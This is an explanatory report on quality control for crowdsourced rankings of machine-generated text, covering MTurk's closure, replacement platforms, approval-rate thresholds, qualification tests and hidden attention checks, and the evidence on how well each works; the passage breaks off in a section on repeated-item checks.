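# Quality Control for Crowdsourced Rankings of Machine-Generated Text

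## How are rankings of machine-generated text collected from a crowd?

Crowdsourcing means splitting a large job into small tasks and paying many people, called workers, to do them through an online platform. The workers are usually strangers to the researcher. Researchers who build or study text-writing systems use crowdsourcing to learn which texts people think are better. A program can count the words in a summary, but the direct way to find out whether people like it is to ask them. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) point out in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* that even experts are unlikely to agree perfectly about summaries, so it makes sense to ask several people. The researcher shows a worker two or more texts, and the worker ranks them from best to worst.

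### One item from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to compare four systems that answer questions. An item is a prompt and the texts to rank for it, such as "Why is the sky blue?" and the four systems' answers. The researcher removes the systems' names so that nobody ranks by reputation, and shuffles the answers separately for each worker because some people favour whatever they read first. Random ordering makes this habit affect all four systems about equally, but it still adds noise to the data.

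The researcher then puts the item on a platform. On Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, the researcher uploads the texts, attaches instructions, chooses how many tasks each person will see, publishes the study and later downloads the judgments (Prolific's *Get Started* lists the steps). The steps were similar on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the marketplace where researchers worked out most of this field's practices, but the terms were different. A "requester" posted a "HIT", short for Human Intelligence Task, and set how many workers could complete it. Workers browsed a list that showed each task's title, reward and time limit. Each worker who accepted a HIT received a separate "assignment", so five workers on one item meant five assignments and, if all went well, five rankings.

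The worker reads the prompt and the four answers, ranks the answers and submits the ranking. Payment then depends on the researcher. On MTurk, approving the work sent the reward to the worker and a fee to Amazon. Rejecting it left the worker unpaid and lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted, which *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) describes as a de facto reputation score. If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work after a preset delay. The default was 30 days, according to *Basics of how to be a good requester*, a guide from Turkopticon. Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group, thought seven days was plenty, since workers didn't know during the delay whether they would be paid. Prolific's *Submissions guide* sets automatic approval at 21 days. It also says the researcher can ask a worker to "return" a submission,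 for example after a technical fault, in which case the worker gives up the reward but avoids a rejection.

It is often hard to tell whether a ranking should be rejected. A worker who labels a photo of a car as a house has plainly made a mistake, but one who ranks the majority's favourite answer last may have clicked without reading or may have disliked the answer. Platforms therefore tell researchers to base rejection on effort. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* reserved rejection for workers who were clearly not trying, and called it inappropriate to penalise someone who had misread the instructions. Prolific tells researchers to pay anyone who finished the study and provided data, unless specific rejection criteria apply. So approval of a ranking means only that nobody objected to it in time, and is not evidence that anyone checked the order.

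### Full rankings, pairs and scales

The item above used a full ranking, in which the worker orders every text at once. Organisers of the WMT machine translation contests used this format in 2015 and 2016, when they had people rank five translations of the same sentence. *Active Evaluation* (2022) describes the usual next step, which is to split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five translations give 5 × 4/2 = 10 comparisons, and the four answers about the sky give six. This is somewhat efficient, but the worker has to keep all five texts in mind and order the mediocre ones even when they are hard to tell apart. The ten comparisons also come from one person in one sitting, so they are much less informative than ten separate opinions.

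A pairwise preference is a ranking of two texts. In Potato, a program for building such tasks, the worker clicks on text A or text B. The researcher can add a button for ties, or swap the buttons for a slider that records how much better one text is. Comparing two texts is about the easiest task to give a worker, but there can be many pairs to compare. The E2E NLG Challenge, a contest for systems that turn structured data into sentences, had 20 main entries and a baseline, which makes 21 × 20/2 = 210 possible pairs for every input. Its organisers, in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), used an algorithm called TrueSkill to work out the overall order from fewer direct comparisons.

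Workers who judge pairs can also give circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A. A full ranking can't record such a cycle, which makes the data tidier without making the worker more consistent.

The third format is a scale. The worker gives each text a score, for instance from 1 to 5, often without seeing the competing texts. Scales have been the most popular choice. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies, or 56%, used Likert scales, which have a fixed set of graded answers. Workers have difficulty keeping their own standard steady from one text to the next. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a worker who gives a badly garbled weather report the lowest score and then has no lower score to give when the next report is worse.

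The same survey describes a 2010 experiment in which Belz and Kow compared preferences with a rating scale on two kinds of generated text. Preferences were more sensitive to differences between systems and varied less from person to person. This is evidence for comparing texts side by side, though *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cautions that studies from before crowdsourcing became widely available relied on small groups of people whose motives differed from those of paid crowd workers.

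*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, notes that a scale provides absolute information that a ranking can't. A ranking of four terrible answers looks the same as a ranking of four excellent ones. Some researchers therefore combine the two formats. In rank-based magnitude estimation (RankME), the worker sees all the texts side by side and gives each a number. *Active Evaluation* reuses data of this type on grammar correction, where people scored eight texts together. Excluding the human-written text leaves seven scores, which form 21 pairs.

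### What bad judgments do to the results

People collect these judgments mainly to compare systems and to train them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, most of them in language technology. Evaluating model outputs was a goal for 58% of the researchers and training models was a goal for 38%. Some had both goals.

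Workers who click at random shrink the measured difference between two systems. For example, if 70% of attentive workers would prefer system A's answers to system B's, but 30% of judgments come from people who click at random, A's share of the judgments falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. System A still wins, but the researcher needs roughly twice as many judgments to distinguish its smaller lead from chance.

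If the careless three in ten always pick the longer text instead of clicking at random, and B's answers are always longer, the share for A becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49, and B wins. Shuffling the order doesn't help, because these raters pick the longer text whichever side of the screen it is on.

The same errors also affect systems trained on workers' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first fit a reward function, a program that scores any text, to workers' pairwise choices, and then train the text-writing system to earn high scores. In the common version, the gap between two texts' scores estimates the logarithm of the odds that a worker prefers one to the other. With attentive workers only, the gap in favour of A would be ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Random clicking shrinks it to ln(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.58, which still correctly favours A. The habit of picking the longer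 text changes it to ln(0.49/0.51) ≈ −0.04, so the system learns, very slightly, to write like B. A reader who doubts a published comparison can ask for the data and recount, but a model that has learned to pad its answers will keep padding them for every user until somebody notices and retrains it.

### Reliability, validity and the means of control

The two kinds of careless worker cause different problems, which matters when deciding how to deal with them. Random clicking harms reliability, the extent to which repeating the procedure would give the same result. Picking the longer text harms validity, the extent to which a judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure. Narimanzadeh, Smirnova and Chen (2023) draw nearly the same distinction for crowd work on subjective questions, between random error and measurement bias. People who always choose the longer text will agree with one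 another perfectly, so their judgments can be highly reliable but useless as a measure of accuracy.

Researchers control quality partly by screening workers before they start. They can require a minimum approval rate or a passing score on a qualification test, which is a trial task with known answers. Many researchers also drop workers who fail attention checks, which are questions hidden in the task that anyone who reads them will answer correctly.

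The group size, usually written k, is the number of workers who independently judge the same item. Raising k increases the cost proportionally and averages out random error, but it does not reduce a bias that workers share. In the invented case, the 0.49 would not change even with a thousand workers, but the researcher would become more confident in it.

The last quality control method is to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely different workers' judgments of the same items match, usually after correcting for chance. Low agreement can result from careless work, unclear instructions or real differences in taste, and the researcher can't tell which from the number alone. High agreement suggests that the judgments are reliable, but they may not be valid measures of what the researcher wants to assess.

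### Mechanical Turk and the platforms after it

All three levers depend on the settings a platform offers, and for two decades that platform was very often Amazon's Mechanical Turk, named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon (2005) announced the service on 2 November 2005 as a way for computer programs to send people tasks such as identifying objects in photographs. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), but Amazon did not say how many were still active when it announced the service's closure.

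Researchers had been leaving MTurk for years, though it is hard to determine how many had left. Robinson, in *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit*, writes that thousands of researchers once ran daily studies through CloudResearch's software for MTurk, and that the number had fallen to single digits per day. Robinson is co-chief executive of CloudResearch, which now sells a competing platform, and the figure covers only that company's tool. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 47% of the experienced researchers said they had used MTurk and 53% said they had used Prolific, though some of that use may have been long before the survey.

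Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk (MTurk) customers on 30 July 2026. In late August it posted a notice that the service would close entirely, and the only reason it gave was "an assessment". Kauffman (2026), a former MTurk worker and Turkopticon organiser, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that most of the workers Kauffman met heard the news from one another, and that Amazon's email followed two days later. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that MTurk would close permanently on 30 September 2026. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, and Amazon approved the rest automatically. The closure also removed MTurk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, two Amazon services that companies use to order data labelling and human review.

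Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect are the nearest replacements. On both, the researcher posts a study, sets the pay and reviews the submissions. Prolific also has a tool for pairwise comparison and for rating AI outputs. Managed annotation firms give the researcher less say in who does the work. The Next Web names Scale AI and Mercor among the companies that now recruit people to train models, and describes the newer firms as selling curated workforces and expert annotation, so much of the selection happens inside the firm.

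Vendors publish flattering figures about themselves, which deserve some suspicion. Gordon (2026), in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, an article on Prolific's site, reports that Prolific admits 13% of the people on its waitlist and that 55% of those pass onboarding, or about 7 in 100 overall. But the 13% depends on demand for workers, so it is a poor measure of how strict the vetting is. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) advertises the platform as first in response quality among nine online samples. The abstract of *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a comparison with 13,053 respondents, doesn't say which sample was best, but it reports large enough differences in attentiveness, effort and honesty that the choice of sample matters. Those respondents were answering surveys, however, and someone who is honest in a survey may still be a poor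 judge of summaries.

When a study protocol written for MTurk is used on another platform, the most obvious problem is the approval-rate threshold. CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings* defines the rate much as Amazon did, so a worker with 5 rejections in 500 projects has a rate of 99%, and researchers can filter by it. But the same rate can reflect different histories because platforms have different rules on rejection. CloudResearch's *Manage Participants* says that researchers on Connect can't reject more than 20% of a study's participants without contacting support, and on Prolific a returned submission never becomes a rejection. The same filter can also work much less well on one platform than on another. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) required an approval rate above 98% on both Prolific and MTurk, and flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants for using AI to answer, compared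 with 83.7% of 49 on MTurk.

According to CloudResearch, no platform can carry over MTurk identities, so researchers who had built their own lists of tested MTurk workers have also lost them and will have to test new people. *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects* (Lee, 2026) tells researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln to review their active ethics protocols and file a change request for studies that the closure affects, including exempt ones still collecting data.

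## Does a high approval rate identify careful workers?

The easiest way to screen workers is to use the record the platform already keeps on them. On MTurk, a requester could set a minimum approval rate, a minimum number of approved tasks and a list of permitted countries, and Amazon blocked everyone else from accepting the task. In the early 2010s, a high approval rate was associated with careful work. It later became much less informative, mainly because requesters rarely rejected anything, and in tests on short stories, screening by approval rate hardly improved the judgments collected.

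### How Amazon calculated the rate

According to *QualificationRequirement*, a page of Amazon's technical manual, MTurk stored the approval rate as a whole number from 0 to 100 and only calculated it once a worker had submitted 100 assignments. Until then, every worker's rate was 100%. This is because a single rejection would lower the rate to 90% for a worker with 10 submissions, but only to 99% for a worker with 100.

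The rule protected newcomers from bad luck, but it also let someone with 30 rejections in 60 submissions pass any threshold a requester could set. The rate was therefore informative only together with a minimum number of approved tasks, and Amazon told requesters who wanted to keep newcomers out to set that minimum above 100.

Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, describe a 95% approval rate and 100 approved tasks as the usual choice in behavioural research. Computer scientists often asked for much more experience. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, looked through blogs, forums and tutorials and found that 5,000 approved tasks or more was a common requirement. Amazon encouraged this to some extent, as four posts on the MTurk blog mentioned the setting, three using 5,000 and one using 10,000.

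Requesters could also ask for "Masters", workers whom Amazon had selected for strong performance over thousands of tasks. They could filter by location too, based on the mailing address workers entered when they opened their accounts.

The task-count filter can exclude most workers. Robinson and colleagues used records from TurkPrime, which later became CloudResearch, and found that close to 35% of MTurk workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks and 72.4% had completed fewer than 1,000. Only 11.3% had completed more than 5,000, but they did nearly two-thirds of all the work. A requester who required 5,000 tasks therefore excluded almost nine in ten workers, but might barely notice because those who remained were online so often.

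It isn't clear that the newcomers were any worse. Robinson and colleagues also recruited people with fewer than 50 completed tasks, and concluded that researchers could use them without losing data quality. But their participants answered personality questions and took part in short psychology experiments, which are very different from ranking four summaries.

### Where the 95% threshold came from

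Robinson and colleagues link the 95% figure to two MTurk experiments published in 2014. The experimenters chose 95% because it was MTurk's default setting, and they called it arbitrary.

In the first experiment, 458 US workers with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates took a personality survey. About 70% of each group also got three attention checks, one of which asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. At least one check was failed by 2.6% of the high-rated workers and 33.9% of the low-rated workers. On the heart attack question, 0.4% of the high-rated workers and 16.4% of the low-rated workers failed.

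The highly rated workers also gave more consistent answers. The experimenters measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when people answer related questions in compatible ways. On a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, alpha was 0.950 for the highly rated workers and 0.865 for the rest. Attention checks made no measurable difference to the data from highly rated workers, so the experimenters concluded that a high approval rate was sufficient without the checks.

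The second experiment is less convincing. The experimenters wrote new attention checks, in case workers had memorised the old ones, and tried to recruit people with approval rates below 90%. In ten days they found about 30, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to a dollar, so they instead compared highly rated workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with those who had completed fewer than 100. Of the experienced workers, 80.3% passed all the new checks, compared with 70.9% of the inexperienced workers.

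About a fifth of the experienced, highly rated workers failed at least one check they hadn't seen before, though some may have failed because the new checks were harder (one made the worker add 3 to an earlier answer). If Amazon's 100-submission rule was already in force, most of the inexperienced workers had an approval rate of 100% regardless of the quality of their work, so the 95% filter hadn't screened them.

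The experimenters also wondered why low-rated workers were so hard to find. Either rejections had driven careless workers off the platform, or requesters were approving work they should have rejected. The experimenters thought the first explanation was more likely, but later evidence mostly supports the second.

### Why almost everyone had a high rate

Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, report how often researchers using CloudResearch's software rejected work on MTurk. Of these thousands of researchers, 49% had never rejected a submission and another 38% had rejected less than 1%. In total, the researchers rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions. Hauser and colleagues compare this with the usual estimate that 8–12% of survey responses are poor.

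For a rough calculation, suppose that 10% of all submissions were poor and that every rejection was deserved. An overall rejection rate of 0.5% then means that researchers rejected 0.5/10 = 5% of the poor work. A worker who did only poor work would expect an approval rate of 95%. One whose work was poor half the time would expect 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 97.5%, and one who was careless on every fifth task would expect 99%. Requesters probably catch blatant cheats more often than this, so the worst workers would have lower rates. Even so, a careless worker could easily stay above 95% for years.

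Researchers had understandable reasons for not rejecting work. Some ethics boards forbid them to withhold a promised payment. Checking submissions takes time, there is no agreed standard for unacceptable work, and a rejection may punish a worker who made an honest effort, especially when the task is a ranking with no correct order. MTurk also approved unreviewed work automatically, so a worker's approval rate rose even when the requester did nothing.

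Matherly (2019), in *A panel for lemons?*, investigated this inflation in five studies with 1,875 MTurk workers. Requesters' evaluations showed a positivity bias, which left workers nearly indistinguishable except at the very top of the scale. Matherly therefore advised researchers to require a 99% approval rate instead of 95%, but cautioned that the tasks in these studies were largely subjective, which may have made differences in quality harder to detect.

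Hauser and colleagues then tested how well workers who met the usual requirements performed. CloudResearch had vetted about 165,000 MTurk workers, approving about 100,000 and blocking about 65,000. It used its own test questions, technical checks (for instance, whether a worker was connecting from another country) and lists of people whom researchers had barred from their studies. Hauser and colleagues recruited roughly 300 people from the approved list, 300 from the blocked list and 300 from among all US workers with a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks.

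Workers who met the usual requirements (the standard group) did better than the blocked workers but worse than the approved ones. On average, approved workers answered 5.25 of six reading comprehension questions correctly, the standard group 4.61 and blocked workers 3.57. The researchers also asked how much people would pay for a soda, and answers ran as high as $780,000. Implausible prices above $20 came from 3.0% of approved workers, 18.8% of the standard group and 35.8% of blocked workers.

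These averages allow an estimate of how much the 95% filter helped. On reading comprehension, the standard group scored what a mixture with (4.61 − 3.57)/(5.25 − 3.57) = 62% approved workers would score. On the soda question, the equivalent figure is (35.8 − 18.8)/(35.8 − 3.0) = 52%. CloudResearch had approved about 61% of everyone it vetted, so the people who passed the filter look about as good as MTurk workers in general, or slightly worse. The comparison is crude, because the standard group included people CloudResearch had never vetted and the mix of active workers may have changed, but it shows no sign that the filter helped.

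Five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, which offered the approved list to its customers, but they registered their plan in advance and published the data. Their claim that quality had fallen calls for more caution. They report that 72% of the standard group passed all the attention checks, compared with 80–90% in earlier years. However, pass rates for unfamiliar checks were already 71% and 80% in the second 2014 experiment, so much of the apparent decline could be due to the choice of checks.

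Hauser and colleagues also surveyed a fourth group, with a 99% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks, but they didn't interpret the results. Nearly everyone in the group was already on one of the two lists, and the whole platform had fewer than 3,500 such workers by their count. The results would otherwise have been a direct test of Matherly's advice.

### Does a 99% threshold work better?

Kummerfeld tested higher thresholds on two tasks with known answers. In the first, workers read a 244-word document and marked every mention of two particular people or things. In the second, they judged how positive or negative ten short texts were. Kummerfeld sorted workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, with about 15 workers per group for each of the two test tasks.

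Workers with approval rates below 99% did consistently badly. On the first task, fewer than a quarter of them reached the pass mark in any group. Among workers at 99% or 100%, the groups with more approved tasks did better on the first task. On the second task, the middle groups of these workers did worse than both the least and the most experienced. Kummerfeld concluded that a requester could lower the minimum to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality.

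This is the best evidence in favour of a strict approval rate, but the groups were small. With 15 people in a group, one worker changes the result by almost 7 percentage points. Workers also selected themselves. Only 216 completed the first task, while 657 opened it and returned it, and returns were more common in the groups that scored well. Experienced workers may have done better partly because they know which jobs to turn down. In a follow-up with 92 workers who had at least a 99% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks, 60 (65%) passed. That is much better than a quarter, but about one in three highly rated workers still failed.

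*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) is the main test of this question for judgments of text quality. It first surveys 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used MTurk to evaluate generated stories, puns, paraphrases and similar texts. In 23 of them, workers ranked two or more outputs. Of the 45 papers, 32 reported no worker qualifications, so a reader can't tell whether they filtered workers. The rest mostly required approval rates of 90–99% and between 500 and 5,000 approved tasks.

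Karpinska and colleagues then varied the filters while keeping the task the same. Workers read fragments of up to 150 words from 200 human-written stories and scored each from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three workers judged each story, and no worker could take part in more than one experiment. The table gives the agreement between the three workers as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

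| Filter | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus 1,000 approved tasks | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The same, plus an English-speaking country | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All of these filters, second day | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| All of these filters, third day | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
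| 90% and 1,000 tasks, countries where English is not the main language | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.09 |

Filtering workers by approval rate and task count hardly changed agreement. When the researchers added the country filter, agreement rose on all four questions. But when they repeated the experiment on another weekday, with different workers who met the same requirements, agreement dropped to chance. It rose again on a third day. Because agreement varied so much between runs of the same experiment, a single comparison between two filters is weak evidence.

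The average scores are better evidence that country matters. Workers from countries where English isn't the main language gave the stories 3.45 for coherence, while the three groups from English-speaking countries gave them 4.11, 3.92 and 4.05. Relevance scores were also lower, at 3.25 against 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. Both sets of workers had to meet the same approval and task-count requirements, so the most likely explanation is that some workers in the first set had trouble reading the stories. An approval rate earned by labelling photographs doesn't measure whether someone can follow a story in English.

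Low agreement doesn't prove that workers were careless, though. People wrote all the stories in these experiments, and many were of similar quality, so there were few clear differences to agree on. Three English teachers who scored the same stories agreed with one another about as little as the workers did on days when the workers agreed more.

Karpinska and colleagues therefore also looked at speed. They couldn't use MTurk's timer, because many workers accepted several tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them. For one worker, MTurk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story, but the researchers calculated that the worker typically took 13. After correcting for this, they found that workers with a median time under 40 seconds per story supplied 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments.

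Raising the requirements to a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks only brought this to 35%, well within the range the researchers had already seen. They blame the reluctance to reject work, and cite an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or more. If that is right, a 98% threshold removes at most 5% of workers.

Kummerfeld's results and these can both be true because the tasks differ. Marking every mention of a name has a right answer, so a worker who skips half the mentions risks a rejection. Someone who has kept a 99% approval rate over thousands of tasks has probably learned to be careful when requesters can spot mistakes. In a ranking of stories, most mistakes go unnoticed, so the same worker has little reason to slow down.

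### What the thresholds cost workers

A requester can raise the required number of approved tasks with one click, but workers then have to complete more tasks to qualify. Kummerfeld collected workers' accounts from Reddit of how long they took to reach 5,000 approved tasks. The times ranged from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. At an assumed 20 hours a week, the median comes to almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. Kummerfeld's abstract calls this 2.25 months of full-time effort, but the same hours would take about five weeks at 40 hours a week. The estimate is rough because people who post about such milestones on Reddit are not a random sample of workers.

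Most of this work is badly paid, since many of the better-paying requesters want experienced workers. Kummerfeld cites earlier research that put the median wage on MTurk at $2.54 an hour, and at $4.14 for tasks that require workers to have a minimum number of approved tasks. At $2.54 an hour, 195 hours of work pays about $495, compared with about $1,414 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A researcher who pays fairly but requires 5,000 approved tasks therefore relies on other requesters to underpay the same workers first.

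High thresholds also make rejections more damaging. A worker with r rejections needs at least r/(1 − t) submissions in total to have an approval rate of t. With one rejection, that is 20 submissions for a 95% threshold and 100 for a 99% threshold. Suppose a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester rejects a batch of 50. The worker's approval rate falls to 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. To get back to 99%, the worker needs 50/0.01 = 5,000 submissions in total, which means 3,950 more tasks without another rejection. At 140 seconds each, those tasks would take about 154 hours.

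Workers had petitioned Amazon about this. Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, which gathered 1,000 signatures, proposed limiting how many rejections could count when a requester rejected everything, for example to ten a day. With that limit, the worker in the example would have kept a 99% approval rate (1,000/1,010).

Amazon told requesters that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey with 148 usable responses from MTurk workers, who described their frustration at losing pay and reputation without an explanation. They said they avoided requesters who rejected a lot of work. Rejecting poor work would make approval rates more informative, but it can also shut a worker out of better-paid jobs for months and drive good workers away from the study. As more requesters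 insist on a 99% approval rate, researchers have more reason not to reject anyone.

The workers in the survey objected most to the Masters requirement, which 55.9% called unreasonable. One worker wrote that nobody had received the status since 2019. If so, a requester who required Masters in 2026 excluded everyone who had joined since 2019, however good they were.

### Thresholds in recent studies and on other platforms

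Researchers kept asking for Masters anyway. For *Cottage*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) paid MTurk workers to rate the quality of computer-generated sounds. They accepted only Masters in the United States with an approval rate above 98% and more than 10,000 approved tasks. Since MTurk stored the rate as a whole number, "above 98%" meant 99% or 100%. They also hid a clip of known quality in every batch and watched for workers who gave everything a middling score, which suggests that even 10,000 approved tasks didn't guarantee careful listening.

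None of this applies directly to the platforms researchers now use. Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect both offer an approval-rate filter, but they also screen workers by their records themselves. Prolific removes people who collect too many rejections and, according to its guidance on data quality, doesn't let banned participants return. CloudResearch keeps only participants with strong ratings active on Connect. The platform has therefore already removed many of the people a researcher's filter would exclude.

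The pressures that inflated approval rates on MTurk also exist on Prolific and Connect. Prolific asks researchers to keep rejections to a minimum because they harm participants. Connect automatically approves unreviewed work after at most 14 days, according to CloudResearch, so inattentive researchers raise people's ratings there too. Without seeing how approval rates are distributed on each platform, it is hard to know whether a 98% threshold would exclude almost nobody or a large part of the pool.

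An approval rate also depends on who was allowed to join the platform. Prolific explains in its *Methodological justification pack responding to reviewer and editor concerns* that applicants must pass an identity check with a video selfie before they can see any studies, whereas MTurk workers registered themselves with less rigorous checks. That could be one reason *A Penny for Your Prompts* found much less AI use on Prolific than on MTurk with the same 98% filter. A researcher who reports only "approval rate above 98%" leaves out the platform, which may be more important.

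Of the old MTurk filters, location probably transfers best to Prolific. On MTurk it relied on an address that workers entered themselves, and some people hid their real location with a virtual private network. Prolific says it verifies participants' current country of residence and keeps it up to date, but most of its language filters rely on what participants report about themselves. For English text, the country filter was only a proxy for reading ability. It excludes fluent readers in India or the Netherlands and admits US residents regardless of how well they read English. A short language test before the main task, which Karpinska and colleagues recommend, measures that ability directly.

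## What do qualification tests and hidden checks add?

Qualification tests and hidden checks measure how a worker does on the task at hand, whereas an approval rate depends on other requesters' tasks and whether those requesters rejected any work. They remove people who don't read or who misunderstand the instructions, which can make the remaining judgments much more consistent. There is much less evidence that they make the judgments more correct.

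### Training and testing before the study

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for reliable judges of summaries among MTurk workers who already had an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. They tested 200 of these workers in four rounds of 50.

The test began by training workers to answer six yes/no questions about whether a summary was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article and focused on the article's main points. Workers saw good and bad examples for each question, then explained the instructions in their own words. Training like this deals with honest misunderstanding, but it does nothing about people who understand the task and don't care. It also teaches workers the researcher's idea of a good summary. That helps if they are meant to judge accuracy, but it is a problem if the aim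 is to learn which summaries people like without being told what to look for.

Workers then read three articles with one summary each and answered the six questions about each summary. The researchers compared the answers with their own. Eight workers got everything right and 18 made one mistake. These 26 workers, 13% of the total, passed.

A test this strict keeps out guessers, but it also turns away many good workers. Three summaries with six questions each make 18 answers. Someone who matches the researchers 90% of the time has only a 45% chance of making at most one mistake (0.9¹⁸ + 18 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.45). For someone who matches them 80% of the time, the chance is about 10%. The answer key also reflects the researchers' opinions, so a worker can lose marks for a reasonable disagreement about an article's main points as well as for a clear error, such as calling a garbled sentence grammatical.

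The last article came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Of the 200 workers, 62 (31%) failed it despite their excellent approval rates. Excluding them raised the average alpha of the four rounds from 0.25 to 0.41. Another 112 workers passed the attention check but made too many mistakes to qualify, so an attention check alone would have admitted them. Someone who skims for highlighted text can pass the check without reading the article.

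*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a check that is harder to pass by skimming. People graded lists of search results, and some lists included a document on an unrelated topic. If someone gave that document any credit, the researchers discarded that person's grades for the whole list. A ranking task could include an answer to a different question, which anyone who reads it should put last. Someone who ranks four texts at random has a 1 in 4 chance of putting it last, but only a 1 in 64 chance of passing three such checks.

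Zhang and colleagues then invited the 26 successful workers to a longer task that tested their endurance. It had ten articles with four machine-written summaries each and took about an hour. Workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for how well it captured the main points. Nineteen workers started the task and 12 finished it.

Workers passed this stage by finishing it, whatever scores they gave. One of the 12 submitted most of the tasks in less time than it usually takes to read the article. When the researchers left this worker out, the group's alpha rose from 0.396 to 0.454. The worker had a 99% approval rate and had passed an attention check and a strict test, but apparently didn't read much during the endurance task. People can be careful during a test and stop once they have passed it.

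The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. Only eight of them completed the main job within a week, which raises the cost to about $64 for each worker who did. The procedure was cheap partly because the test paid only $1, or $2 an hour by the researchers' own figures, and 174 of the 200 workers earned nothing more.

### What the tested workers were better at

In the main job, workers compared four summaries with a reference summary 30 times. They scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in each summary appeared in the reference, and how much of the information in the reference appeared in each summary. The eight tested workers had an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who did the same job but hadn't taken the test.

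Practice may explain some of this gap, since the tested workers had been trained and did all 30 tasks, while the others did about two each. But the gap is far larger than any gain Karpinska and colleagues got from raising approval-rate requirements. Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch reached 0.513 on the same job, so a researcher may be able to buy roughly the same consistency from a vendor.

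It is much less clear that the tested workers were right. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 questions and compared the workers' median scores with experts' scores. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. An interval this wide would normally come from ten data points, not 50. The true agreement between workers and experts could therefore be anywhere from very poor to fairly good.

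GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96, so the experts' scores were not just noise. Zhang and colleagues accept that their procedure doesn't guarantee correct judgments and suggest adding a separate check for this.

They also say that the tested workers agreed with one another better than three researchers who did the same endurance task. The best pair of workers had a Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.55, while the researchers' kappa only reached 0.268. But 12 workers form 66 pairs and three researchers form only three, so the best pair of workers would probably have a higher kappa even if the two groups were equally consistent.

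### Repeated items and damaged texts

A test before the study can't catch someone who loses interest during it, so researchers also hide checks in the main work. One is to show a worker the same pair of texts twice, some time apart, and compare the two judgments. Over several repeats, this exposes workers who click randomly, since they pick the same text both times in only about half of the pairs. Swapping the two texts the second time also exposes workers who always pick the one on the left. The check still misses workers who always pick the longer text, because their judgments are consistent.

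In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) asked MTurk workers to score from 0 to 100 how well an English translation expressed the meaning of a reference translation. Some workers read the translations and others listened to them. About 20 of every 100 translations were checks, either exact repeats or copies in which the researchers had replaced words at random.

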